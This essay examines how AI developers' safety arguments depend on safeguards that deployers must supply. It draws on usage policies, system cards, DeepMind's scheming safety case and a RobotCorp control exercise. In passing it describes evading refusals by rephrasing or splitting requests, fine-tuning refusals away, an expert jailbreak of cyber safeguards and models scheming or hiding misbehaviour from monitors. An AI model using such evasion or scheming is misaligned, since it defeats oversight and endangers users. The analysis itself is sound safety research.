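# Safety arguments that rely on safeguards AI deployers must put in place

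## Who supplies the model, who deploys it and what is asked of them

Many people use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies, through products made by organizations other than the one that trained the model. A *developer* trains a model and sells access to it. Only a handful of companies do this, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A *deployer* is a business or public body, such as a clinic, bank, school or software firm, that buys this access and builds the model into a product. The *end user* is the person typing into that product. There is often also an *affected person* who never uses the product, such as a tenant whose application a landlord ranks with a model's help.

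Developers sell access to their models under a published *usage policy*, which sets out what customers may use the models for and what precautions they must take. Precautions that only the customer can carry out, such as having a doctor read medical advice before a patient sees it, are called *deployer-side safeguards*. A developer may count these safeguards when arguing that a model is safe enough to release, even though it usually does not check that customers have put them in place.

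The names of the roles vary. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, calls deployers "operators", and the EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider".

### One request, there and back

Suppose a patient types into the chat window on a clinic's website, "My ankles have been swelling since I started the new blood pressure tablets. Should I stop taking them?" She can see the window, the reply and any notices the clinic has put on the page, but she can change only what she types.

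The clinic's software receives the message first and adds text to it before passing it to the model. This text usually includes a standing instruction, the system prompt, which sets out what the chatbot is for and what it should avoid. It may also include earlier messages or extracts from the patient's record. The clinic, or the software firm it hired, writes the instruction, picks the model and decides what happens to the reply. It could filter out anything about medication and send it to a nurse. It cannot retrain the model, and it learns how the model fails mostly from what the developer chooses to publish and from its own mistakes.

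From there the request goes to the developer, either directly or through a cloud company that resells access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies equally to direct customers and to those who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require any business that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models to get approval first. Neither policy specifies what a reseller must record or pass on, so a developer may see less of this traffic than of the requests it receives directly.

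The developer does most of what it can to shape a reply during training, before the request reaches the model. Anthropic warns in the constitution that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. While the model is running, the developer can still block certain outputs, and afterwards it can look for patterns of misuse and warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. But the developer sees only the text of the instruction, the message and the reply. The clinic decides whether the reply goes straight to the patient's screen or waits in a nurse's queue, and the text can look the same either way. If the clinic has instead downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has released for anyone to run, the developer does not see even the text.

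The reply comes back by the same route, so the clinic's software is the last place where anyone can catch a bad answer before the patient reads it. The developer will almost certainly never learn what she then does about her tablets.

In their legal study *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm actually occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable. Nobody has a complete picture, partly because of commercial confidentiality and partly because a company may not know it has created a risk. Risks that arise only when the parts are combined are especially difficult. For example, a model might handle medication questions sensibly whenever it has a list of the patient's other drugs,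 but the clinic's record system might leave that list out, and each company could test its own part and find nothing wrong.

Developers still have a reason for handing work over to deployers. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says its customers are best placed to deal with the risks specific to their product because they control its design, user base and content flows. This seems right about their position, since only the clinic can put a nurse between the model and the patient. The claim is weaker if it is also about competence, because the same clinic may have little idea which answers the nurse should worry about.

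### What a safety argument is

A *safety argument* is the reasoning and evidence a developer uses to claim that a model is safe enough to release. A *safety case* sets out that argument in a structured form that others can review, and the nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough when people use it in a particular setting. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives to be met, the arguments that the developer has met them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the safety case holds. The scope includes assumptions, such as how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work.

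Here is a very small one for the clinic, with an invented figure:

- Claim: the model is safe enough to supply to clinics for answering patients' questions.
- Reason: dangerous advice will rarely reach a patient, because a qualified person reads the advice first and can change it.
- Evidence: in a trial, nurses who read the model's answers before release caught nine in ten of the dangerous ones.
- Assumption: the clinics that use the model have such a person reading.

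The evidence covers only nurses who were there to read, not clinics that never assigned one. The fourth line assumes that clinics do assign one, and no evidence supports it. An assumption like this is a *condition of use*, a stated condition that the deployer must meet for the developer's safety claim to hold.

The usage policy requires a reviewer, but that requirement doesn't fill the gap. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as an argument about outcomes. It has to show that the system *is* safe enough, and a rule requiring review only establishes a procedure. They also start from the presumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so an unsupported assumption leaves the claim unproved.

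Their paper is mainly about catastrophes. In its worked sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event that kills a thousand people is one in ten million or more. They say the method could be used for other risks, and the clinic's four lines have the same structure on a much smaller scale. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say they give false assurance. An argument with an empty fourth line could do that.

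### What the developers ask for

Four deployer-side safeguards recur in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and, for comparison, Google: human review, disclosure, moderation, and limits on subject matter. Anthropic's policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and OpenAI's takes effect on 20 November 2026.

Anthropic is most specific about human review, which it requires for recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one, and stays responsible for the result. Some decisions wholly in the affected person's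 favour, such as paying an insurance claim, can go ahead without review where the law permits, but a partial approval does not count as favourable.

The patient's question about her tablets clearly falls within the medical area, which includes advice on stopping a medication. If she had asked whether blood pressure tablets can cause swollen ankles, the exclusion for general information would probably have applied, and no review would have been needed. A patient might well ask both questions within a minute, so the clinic has to build software that can tell them apart, have someone review everything, or keep the chatbot away from the subject.

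OpenAI addresses the same issue with two prohibitions. The first bars automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The second bars building or offering tools that give people tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The clinic's chatbot would very likely fall under the second prohibition, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much involvement is appropriate.

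Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. In high-risk fields such as employment, healthcare and housing, it forbids automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights if no human supervises them. A landlord who lets a model reject tenants unsupervised would breach it. But telling a patient to stop her tablets is advice, which is hard to describe as a decision about her rights, so the wording of this one policy might not require the clinic to have a nurse.

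In this year's revision, Anthropic added separate controls for machines that act physically. If the clinic let the model adjust an infusion pump without human approval, a qualified person would have to be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time, and the pump would have to stop or hold a safe state if it lost its connection to Anthropic's services. The dose limits would have to be built into the pump or a controller independent of the model's output. Unlike the other controls, these limits work whether or not anyone is paying attention once an engineer has built them in.

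Anthropic requires two kinds of disclosure. Anyone who receives advice or is the subject of a decision in the eleven areas must be told clearly that AI helped produce it. This includes people who never used a chatbot, such as a rejected tenant. Every consumer-facing chatbot must also tell people that they are dealing with AI, at least at the start of each session or somewhere in the product's interface, though the notice need not name Claude. OpenAI's policies contain no general duty to disclose AI use, but they bar deceit, impersonation and implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials. Google bars customers from claiming that a human alone created generated content, if the aim is to deceive. A clinic that put up no notice and made no false claim would breach Anthropic's rule but probably not OpenAI's or Google's.

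Moderation means screening what people put into a product and what comes out of it, by automatic filters or by staff. In their policies, the suppliers ask for it mostly where children are involved. Anthropic makes every customer building on its programming interface responsible for safeguards against child sexual exploitation on its own service. For products that children use directly, Anthropic lists age verification, content filtering and monitoring among the measures a deployer should take, but lets the deployer choose those that suit the product. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* similarly includes filters and a way to escalate high-risk conversations among its "reasonable steps". OpenAI also supplies moderation tools to its customers, but that does not mean it knows whether they have switched them on. A clinic for adults would find little instruction in these policies to run its own filter.

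Some limits on subject matter are set by the developer and bind both deployers and end users. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content and any use in making or suggesting criminal justice decisions; OpenAI prohibits real-money gambling and political campaigning. The deployer has to keep its product within these limits, and Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's reading of the Anthropic policy, warns that a company running a customer chatbot may be exposed by what its users do. A deployer can also set tighter limits than the developer requires. The clinic with no nurse to spare can confine its chatbot to appointments and opening hours. The limit then replaces review, and the safety argument depends on the chatbot staying within it.

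A usage policy also serves a legal purpose. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that disclaimers and terms of this sort are one way developers protect themselves from claims, by shifting liability onto users. A clause can do this even if no clinic changes its practice, which is a reason not to treat it as evidence of what clinics do.

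The developers enforce their rules. Anthropic has a detection and monitoring team, OpenAI also monitors use, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Such monitoring can find a chatbot that is writing malware, but it is poorly suited to detecting that a deployer has left out a required nurse. Anthropic goes further for products that serve children, promising periodic audits, though its guidelines tie its demand that deployers add safeguards to a high rate of violations.

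A developer has to decide how much weight to give safeguards that it neither builds nor checks. If it gives them none, the model will look more dangerous than it is in clinics where a nurse does read the answers. Counting them in full, as the four-line argument does, can understate the danger. Suppose that the model would give 100 dangerous answers across all the clinics using it, and that nurses catch nine in ten of those they read. With a nurse in every clinic, 10 get through. If half of the dangerous answers come up in clinics where nobody is reading, 55 get through, but the developer's trial results would be the same in both cases.

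## Deciding which safeguards can be left to deployers

For each hazard, a developer can build a safeguard into the model or its own service, require the deployer to provide one, or do both. For the patient who asked about stopping her tablets, the developer could train the model to tell people to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first. It could also run a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, and block replies that change a patient's dose. Or it could let the model answer freely and require the clinic to have a nurse read the answer.

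A built-in safeguard affects every customer, including those who don't need it. A hospital pharmacist asking about a dose would get the same cautious reply as a patient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, warns that making models refuse harmful requests more reliably can also make them refuse legitimate medical questions. A deployer's safeguard, such as having a nurse review the model's answers, doesn't get in the pharmacist's way, but it protects only the patients of clinics that use it. Using both kinds of safeguard costs more, and the developer and deployer may each become less careful if they assume the other will catch mistakes.

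### The case for leaving safeguards to deployers

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. Their main example is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

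In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trying to fix this by telling the model more. To judge intent, they write, a model would need something like extensive access to the user's personal information. That would break the basic computer security rule that a system should have no more access than its task requires, and it would create new ways for data to leak.

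Safety engineers reach a similar view. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli distinguish "upstream" safety work, which tries to keep a general-purpose model in line with human values as it becomes more capable, from "downstream" work, which traces how one failure leads to another until someone gets hurt by a particular system in a particular place. Nobody can say how dangerous a robot is without knowing where it will work, because a bump that a factory worker would hardly notice could break a frail care home resident's hip.

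Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports leaving less to deployers than it seems to. They wrote mainly about misuse, and the defences they recommend, such as email scanners and browser warnings, protect the people under attack. When they say that defences belong downstream of the model, they don't mean that the model's customers, who may be the attackers in the phishing example, should police themselves.

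The point about context carries over to the clinic, perhaps better than to phishing. The clinic knows which other drugs the patient takes and wants to use that knowledge to keep her well. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude over-reliance on flawed medical and legal advice from their argument, and say that studying the models themselves makes sense there. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so the model should refuse to produce it.

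### The case against

A deployer can know its setting well but, as Reed and colleagues pointed out, lack the technical skill to manage the risk. In their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals and small businesses among the organizations that lack the capacity to defend against cyberattacks. They want public investment to build that capacity, but a developer releasing a model this month has to account for the capacity these organizations have now.

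*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on their own examples). It finds that these companies are so numerous and varied that one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all. Such a company may also lack the access or information it needs to find the risks it has created, while the original developer can't predict every modification. The study doesn't cover a clinic that uses a model unchanged, but the clinic probably knows even less about how the model works.

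A deployer may also be unable to apply a safeguard well because no company sees the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. The company's database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service reads them and predicts a crisis. A model then writes a therapeutic reply to the crisis, and the system files a formal report about him, although he was only having a bad afternoon. Requiring the employer to "moderate the chatbot" would not help much if the employer can't see why the outside service predicted a crisis.

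More generally, delegation goes wrong when a developer makes deployers responsible for a risk but keeps control over it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites American experience with software providers that shifted risk management onto their users, which can undermine that management. The paper also argues that delegation can be inefficient. If a model sometimes reproduces sensitive personal data from its training, the developer can limit this once, whereas otherwise every deployer would have to build its own filter.

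*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, proposes that deployers should address the risks of their particular uses, not risks to society as a whole. It also draws a comparison with car makers, who must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a car even where a contract forbids it. By that reasoning, a developer that can foresee clinics skipping the nurse should plan for it, whatever its usage policy requires.

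### Four tests

These arguments support different conclusions because they concern different hazards. A developer can sort the hazards by asking four questions about each.

*Who has the context?* Whoever applies a safeguard must be able to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. For the patient's tablets, this requires her medical record, which the clinic holds. For a request to reproduce a stranger's personal data, the request and the reply may be enough, and the developer's own system can check both.

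Whether a safeguard can be left to deployers depends partly on who can detect its failure. A nurse may notice a wrong answer about one patient. She is much less likely to notice that the model gets one in fifty answers about a rare drug wrong, because she may see only two answers about that drug a year. The developer could find this fault by asking the model thousands of questions before release.

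Whether a safeguard can be left to deployers depends partly on whether they can undo it. A clinic manager can move the nurse to another ward in an afternoon, but cannot switch off a filter that runs on the developer's servers unless the developer offers a switch.

A developer can more safely leave a safeguard to deployers when the harm can be reversed, as when a bank refunds a wrong charge. A safeguard against deaths has to work before the harm occurs, so the developer should not let it depend solely on a deployer it has never checked.

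The answers about context and detection show who can run a safeguard. If they point to different parties, both probably need to address the hazard. The answer about reversibility determines how much failure the safety argument can tolerate. If the deployer has both the motive and the means to remove the safeguard, the developer should give it no credit regardless of the other answers, even if the deployer knows the setting well.

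### Well-meaning and hostile deployers

A safeguard that 99 per cent of deployers adopt can protect nearly every ordinary user, yet might not stop someone who is looking for a deployer without it. Suppose that 100 clinics offer a chatbot to equal numbers of patients, and 99 of them have a nurse read the answers. Then 99 patients in 100 have a nurse who can catch mistakes, and no patient goes looking for the clinic without one. Now suppose that 100 companies offer a chatbot for biologists, and 99 of them check who their customers are. A person who wants to make a weapon can try one company after another until he finds the one that doesn't check, or he can open a developer account and become a deployer himself.

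Delegation suits safeguards against accidents because a well-meaning deployer shares their aim, so clear instructions and useful tools make it more likely to do the work. Many well-meaning deployers will still be busy or short of money. The clinic that moves its nurse during a flu outbreak doesn't want to harm anyone, and a reminder or an inspection might get it to bring her back. Neither would affect someone who set up the product to cause harm.

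An honest deployer's safeguards can help protect against hostile end users. For example, a company selling laboratory software might verify that each customer works for a real laboratory and notice any who behave oddly. The model's developer could count this protection in its safety argument for that company's traffic, but not for the model as a whole, because an attacker would seek access elsewhere.

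### Four hazards

Wrong medication advice mostly passes the tests for delegation. The clinic has the context and the nurse, and it doesn't want to remove the safeguard, though the cost may tempt it to. But some of the harm is permanent, since suddenly stopping certain heart drugs can kill, and a single clinic is unlikely to notice a rare fault. A sensible division would have the developer test the model's knowledge of drugs, publish the weak spots and train the model to ask what else the patient is taking, while the clinic supplies the patient's record and the nurse. The safety argument can then rely on both sets of safeguards, but it needs evidence for each.

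An employer knows the job and the applicants but can't see that a hiring screen is biased by reading one application. Suppose a model passes 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of equally qualified women. A firm with 20 applicants of each sex would see about ten men and eight women go through, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 of each, it would see about 1,000 men and 800 women, a gap too large to be chance. Most small employers will never have enough applicants to notice the bias, and a reviewer who checks each recommendation separately could approve all of them without detecting it.

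The developer can do better here by testing the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex. The firm that sells the screening software may be able to combine results from many employers. The useful deployer-side safeguard is therefore a regular count of who passes the screening, done by whoever has enough applicants for the count to be informative. Employers are rarely hostile, but they have little reason to look for a fault that does them no visible harm. The harm to applicants is also hard to undo, because someone else has the job and the rejected applicant may never learn why they were rejected.

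A sixteen-year-old using a homework app might write that she has been thinking of hurting herself. The argument that models lack context is weak here, because much of the warning is in the conversation. The model can recognise the warning, avoid giving dangerous information and urge her to contact someone who can help. The app's maker may know her age, which the model can only guess, and may be able to reach a parent or a school. But the maker may never have thought about suicide when building a homework app, and she could suffer permanent harm within an hour.

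The developer should therefore build in a response that works even if the deployer has done nothing. Safety training alone may not be enough. The Knight institute's essay on risk governance cites reports that its effect weakens over long conversations. A separate classifier run on the conversation would add a second check. The deployer can then add age checks and a person who can take over, as OpenAI's guidance for products aimed at under-18s already suggests. The deployer should expect false alarms like the one in Neumann and Singh's example, which could teach a teenager not to confide in anyone.

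Help with a biological weapon fails the test of whether harm can be undone, and no result on the other three tests makes up for that. The deployer may be the only party that knows the purpose of a request, and a deployer seeking a weapon would hide it. A usage policy that forbids weapons work gives the developer grounds to close an account, but it cannot support a claim that the model won't help make a weapon, because that would assume the attacker obeys the policy.

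Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a would-be biological attacker's hardest steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result, and that most of the questions he would ask are ordinary biology. In their 2026 essay they accept that AI may lower some information barriers, but they would still rely mainly on defences outside the AI system, such as better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A safety argument might reasonably cite this screening as a downstream safeguard, since the attacker doesn't run the company that fills the order. It would take separate evidence to show that the screening works, and the screening wouldn't justify counting the deployer's promise as a safeguard.

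The developer can still train the model to refuse, run classifiers, check identities and monitor accounts over time. These measures have gaps too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can get past a refusal by rephrasing a request, and past some classifiers by splitting it into innocent-looking steps or across several accounts. But the developer can test for these gaps and close some of them without anyone else's cooperation.

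### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes a *hosted* model, which runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer of a hosted model can block replies, cut off customers, and correct a fault for everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to find misuse by reviewing an account's past activity than by building safety into the model, because an account may contain hundreds of requests, each of which may look innocent on its own.

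A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up these measures. The model keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the parameters can train it away. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to reverse than refusal training, but an attacker can still supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or including it in a request.

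With an open-weight model, the clinic loses less than the maker of the homework app. It can still have a nurse review the model's output before it reaches the patient, and it can run the model without sending the patient's record to another company. But if the developer later discovers that the model is wrong about a drug, the clinic will keep using the faulty version until someone there replaces it. The maker of the homework app loses the developer's classifier and has to install one itself. Ready-made classifiers exist, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and OpenAI's model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models warns that developers may need to add safeguards. The app's users are protected by a classifier only if its maker reads that warning and acts on it. The safety argument then relies on one safeguard instead of the two a hosted model would have had, and the party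 responsible for it is the one least likely to have planned for the problem.

For weapons, an open-weight developer has to base its safety argument on what the model can do after a determined person has removed its refusals. It might show that even then the model gives little useful help, or little more than people can already get from other models and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger a model adds beyond those existing sources its *marginal risk*. The comparison has to be with what is available on the day of release, and it doesn't depend on deployers keeping their promises.

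## Finding where a safety argument depends on deployers

To judge how far a safety argument relies on deployers, a reviewer must first find the places where it does, and developers spread these over several documents. A usage policy lists what deployers must do. A *system card*, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards, may mention deployers only briefly. A safety case can depend on deployers without mentioning them.

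Developers sometimes state a dependency outright, naming who must act and what they must do, as Anthropic's policy does for human review. Sometimes they write that customers "can" do something, or will need to "in some contexts", and leave open whether the safety claim requires it. To find a hidden dependency, the reviewer has to ask what must be true for the conclusion to follow. For example, the last line of the clinic's four-line argument assumes that clinics assign a reader. If the developer deleted that line, the argument would still depend on the nurses.

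### Three roles for one sentence

Suppose a developer writes, "Clinics must have a qualified person read medical advice before a patient sees it." That sentence can play three different roles in a safety argument.

If the developer counts the nurse as a reduction in risk, as in the clinic's four-line argument, it needs evidence that clinics have nurses reading and that the nurses notice mistakes.

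Or the developer may be claiming only that the model is safe *if* a nurse reads the answers. This can be true even when no clinic has a nurse, because the claim then covers no clinic. The claim is honest, but it doesn't justify selling the model to clinics without a nurse. A developer that sells to everybody needs a way to turn those clinics away, or a separate argument about them.

The sentence may also serve only to assign blame, as liability clauses in usage policies can. In that case, it makes the patient safer only if fear of blame makes clinics more careful, and the developer would need evidence for that too.

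A reviewer can usually tell which role the sentence plays by deleting it and rereading the conclusion. If the expected harm goes up, the developer was counting the safeguard as risk reduction. If the claim now covers clinics that the evidence doesn't, the developer was using the sentence to limit the scope. If the only change is who would be at fault, the developer was using it to assign blame.

Writers slip between these roles because the wording hardly changes. A usage policy might read, "The clinic is responsible for having medical advice reviewed." An engineer writing the risk assessment turns this into, "With review in place, few dangerous answers will reach patients." Someone shortens that to "Few dangerous answers will reach patients" for the summary. The policy makes the clinic responsible for review, and the assessment makes a claim that holds only if review happens. The summary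 leaves out that condition, as if every clinic did the review, though nobody has checked any clinic. After an accident, the developer may return to the policy's wording and point out that the clinic was responsible.

Vague wording makes a safety argument harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which limits what outsiders can check. Those phrases concerned the companies' own actions, but if a safety argument describes a deployer's actions the same way, nobody can establish later whether the deployer did what the argument needed.

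### The gpt-oss model card

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accompanied two open-weight models. OpenAI calls it a model card rather than a system card because many other organizations will build and maintain the systems around the models. It writes that "in some contexts" developers and enterprises will need "extra safeguards in order to replicate the system-level protections" of its hosted models. (By "developers" OpenAI means people who build products on its models, who are deployers in the terms used here. Misreading that word can make a deployer's job look like the model maker's.)

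OpenAI doesn't say in that passage which contexts its warning covers or which safeguards they call for. How the warning affects the safety argument depends on which conclusion the reviewer tests it against.

OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss-120b is safe from catastrophic misuse depends very little on deployers, which is to OpenAI's credit. OpenAI trained its own versions of the model to comply with unsafe requests and to do well at biology and hacking tasks, imitating a skilled attacker with a large budget. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that even these versions did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" capability in either area. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests one or more existing open models came close to the altered model. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11. The tests may not have been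 hard enough, but the conclusion doesn't assume that any deployer adds a safeguard.

For everyday harms, the card relies more on deployers. OpenAI trained the models to follow a deployer's standing instructions over an end user's, but found that they did this worse than its hosted model o4-mini. A deployer may therefore find it harder to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, by writing instructions against them. OpenAI's answer to this measured weakness is that deployers can train the models further and so "have a path toward more robustness if needed". But a clinic that told the chatbot never to discuss medication would have less protection than it may expect, and very few clinics are going to retrain a model.

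OpenAI's argument about factual errors also depends on deployers. In a test without internet access, gpt-oss-120b answered about 78 per cent of short factual questions wrongly. OpenAI notes that looking things up tends to reduce such errors, which is probably right, but the deployer has to connect the model to a reliable source.

OpenAI states much more plainly what deployers must do about the reasoning the models write before answering. It chose not to train this text to look acceptable, because a model under that pressure might learn to hide misbehaviour from anyone monitoring it. The reasoning can therefore contain made-up or unsafe material, and OpenAI tells deployers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users. The claim that the models follow OpenAI's safety policies by default does not extend to this reasoning.

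The health section also limits the models' scope. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches its hosted o3 model on a test of health conversations and hopes the models will widen access to health information, but it states that they are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease. Advice on stopping blood pressure tablets is therefore outside their intended use. A clinic impressed by the test score could easily miss this exclusion, which could then be used to assign blame after an accident.

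### What 2026 system cards leave to API customers

When a developer hosts the model itself, it handles more of the safeguards, so the dependencies on deployers are smaller and easier to overlook. On 24 April 2026 OpenAI updated its system card for GPT-5.5 to describe safeguards for customers who use the model through its API, the interface that deployers' software uses to send requests. The safeguards it lists against cyberattacks are refusal training, a two-stage monitor that blocks high-risk replies, and action against accounts that show signs of misuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found the full set of safeguards sufficient.

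Customers control one part of that set. A customer whose product serves many people "can include a safety identifier field" in its requests, which lets OpenAI trace misuse to one end user and act against that person alone. If the customer leaves the field out, OpenAI may have to choose between restricting the whole product and letting the attacker continue. OpenAI counts the set as risk reduction, but the word "can" makes this part optional, and its section on cyber safeguards doesn't report how much traffic carries the identifier.

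The finding may not depend much on the field, since the field's main stated purpose is to spare innocent users and the monitor works without it. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a jailbreak in six hours of expert work that defeated the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The less certain it is that the monitor works, the more it matters whether OpenAI can find and remove the person behind an attack.

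In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. It acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, whereas its existing checks on this traffic judge each interaction separately. OpenAI was previewing a system to close that gap. Until the system is running, a general claim that the developer watches for patterns of misuse seems not to cover these customers unless they do the watching themselves, and someone who read only the system card would have no reason to suspect this.

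A single ambiguous word can also hide a dependency on deployers. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports that the model's results on disallowed sexual content differed significantly from its predecessor's. OpenAI adds a filter outside the model to keep graphic material from reaching "users in production", and extra protections for users it believes are under 18. The maker of a homework app built on the model needs to know whether "production" includes the app. If it means only OpenAI's own products, the app's teenage users have the model without the filter, and the maker has to supply one.

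A system card can also limit a claim without requiring anyone to act. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is a fair limit on what the tests show, but it means a deployer in an untested setting must run its own tests or go without test evidence. OpenAI itself monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour and triggers alerts when necessary. An alert prevents harm only if somebody responds to it, so a reviewer should still ask who receives it.

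### DeepMind's safety case

Dependencies are hardest to see when the developer is also the deployer. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. The case dealt with *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked at least one of two abilities it would need: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation, including the oversight it was under.

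An *inability argument* claims that a model can't do the harm, even without safeguards. A *control argument* allows that the model might do harm if left alone, and relies on the checks around it. A deployer who gets the model can reuse an inability argument as it stands, but can reuse a control argument only after building the checks it relies on.

DeepMind supported the claim about stealth by comparing the model with its own employees. Ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill. Without that oversight, the conclusion doesn't follow, because even an unskilled saboteur can do great damage when nobody is checking.

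Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months on the case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its structure and some of its weak points. But they could not find out what the oversight consisted of, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail.

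The reviewers also doubted the comparison with employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This happened without any stealth, through access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary checks. A model can also produce more work than people can read, and faster. DeepMind had raised some of these doubts but went ahead without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. However, the reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make a real decision or had meant it as research.

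### The RobotCorp trial

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes an exercise in which an imaginary customer, RobotCorp, tried to use that safety case. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories, and its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people played the firm's safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. RobotCorp already had a safety case for code written by humans, so the team looked only at what the agent would add.

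The team originally planned to approve Gemini for general use within the firm and to treat DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made part of RobotCorp's own, much as a manufacturer relies on a supplier's evidence for a brake. It dropped this plan for three reasons.

One was the size of the harm. DeepMind had not defined "severe", so the external reviewers used their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death. Under the reviewers' threshold, DeepMind's conclusion could still hold if a robot killed a factory worker.

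DeepMind had also made its claim for deployment inside Google, where it could assume that oversight checks existed and worked. Barrett and colleagues wrote that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment with the controls", and concluded that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case all along. The distinction between inability and control made little practical difference while the model stayed inside Google. Once another company uses the model, Google's internal checks become deployer-side safeguards that the new deployer may not have, and may not know it needs.

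The third obstacle was that a customer could not resolve the remaining doubts from outside. DeepMind's authors and the external reviewers had both identified defeaters, which are doubts that would break a step in the argument if left unanswered.

So the team changed the question and assumed that the agent might be scheming. It let only product developers use the agent, not the safety team, and designed its own controls. Physical limits on the robot would hold whatever the software did. Every code change would have to match an approved request. Automated tools the agent couldn't alter would check the code, and two people would review safety-relevant changes without first seeing the agent's explanation. Another check would look for harmful code spread over several innocent-looking changes. If RobotCorp caught the agent scheming, it would suspend the agent and withdraw the agent's work.

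The team withdrew the inherited assumption that oversight works as well on an AI as on people, because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could show it to be wrong. The team replaced it with a test in which people would plant harmful changes in the code, written as if by an adversary at least as good as RobotCorp's best reviewer, and count how many the checks caught. It had not yet set the share the checks had to catch or gathered the evidence. It marked one of the 18 defeaters in its table as superseded, and the rest remained unresolved, including the concern that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. The team could not support a decision to deploy, so it narrowed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for further work on the controls. It had not compared the cost of that work with the time the agent would save.

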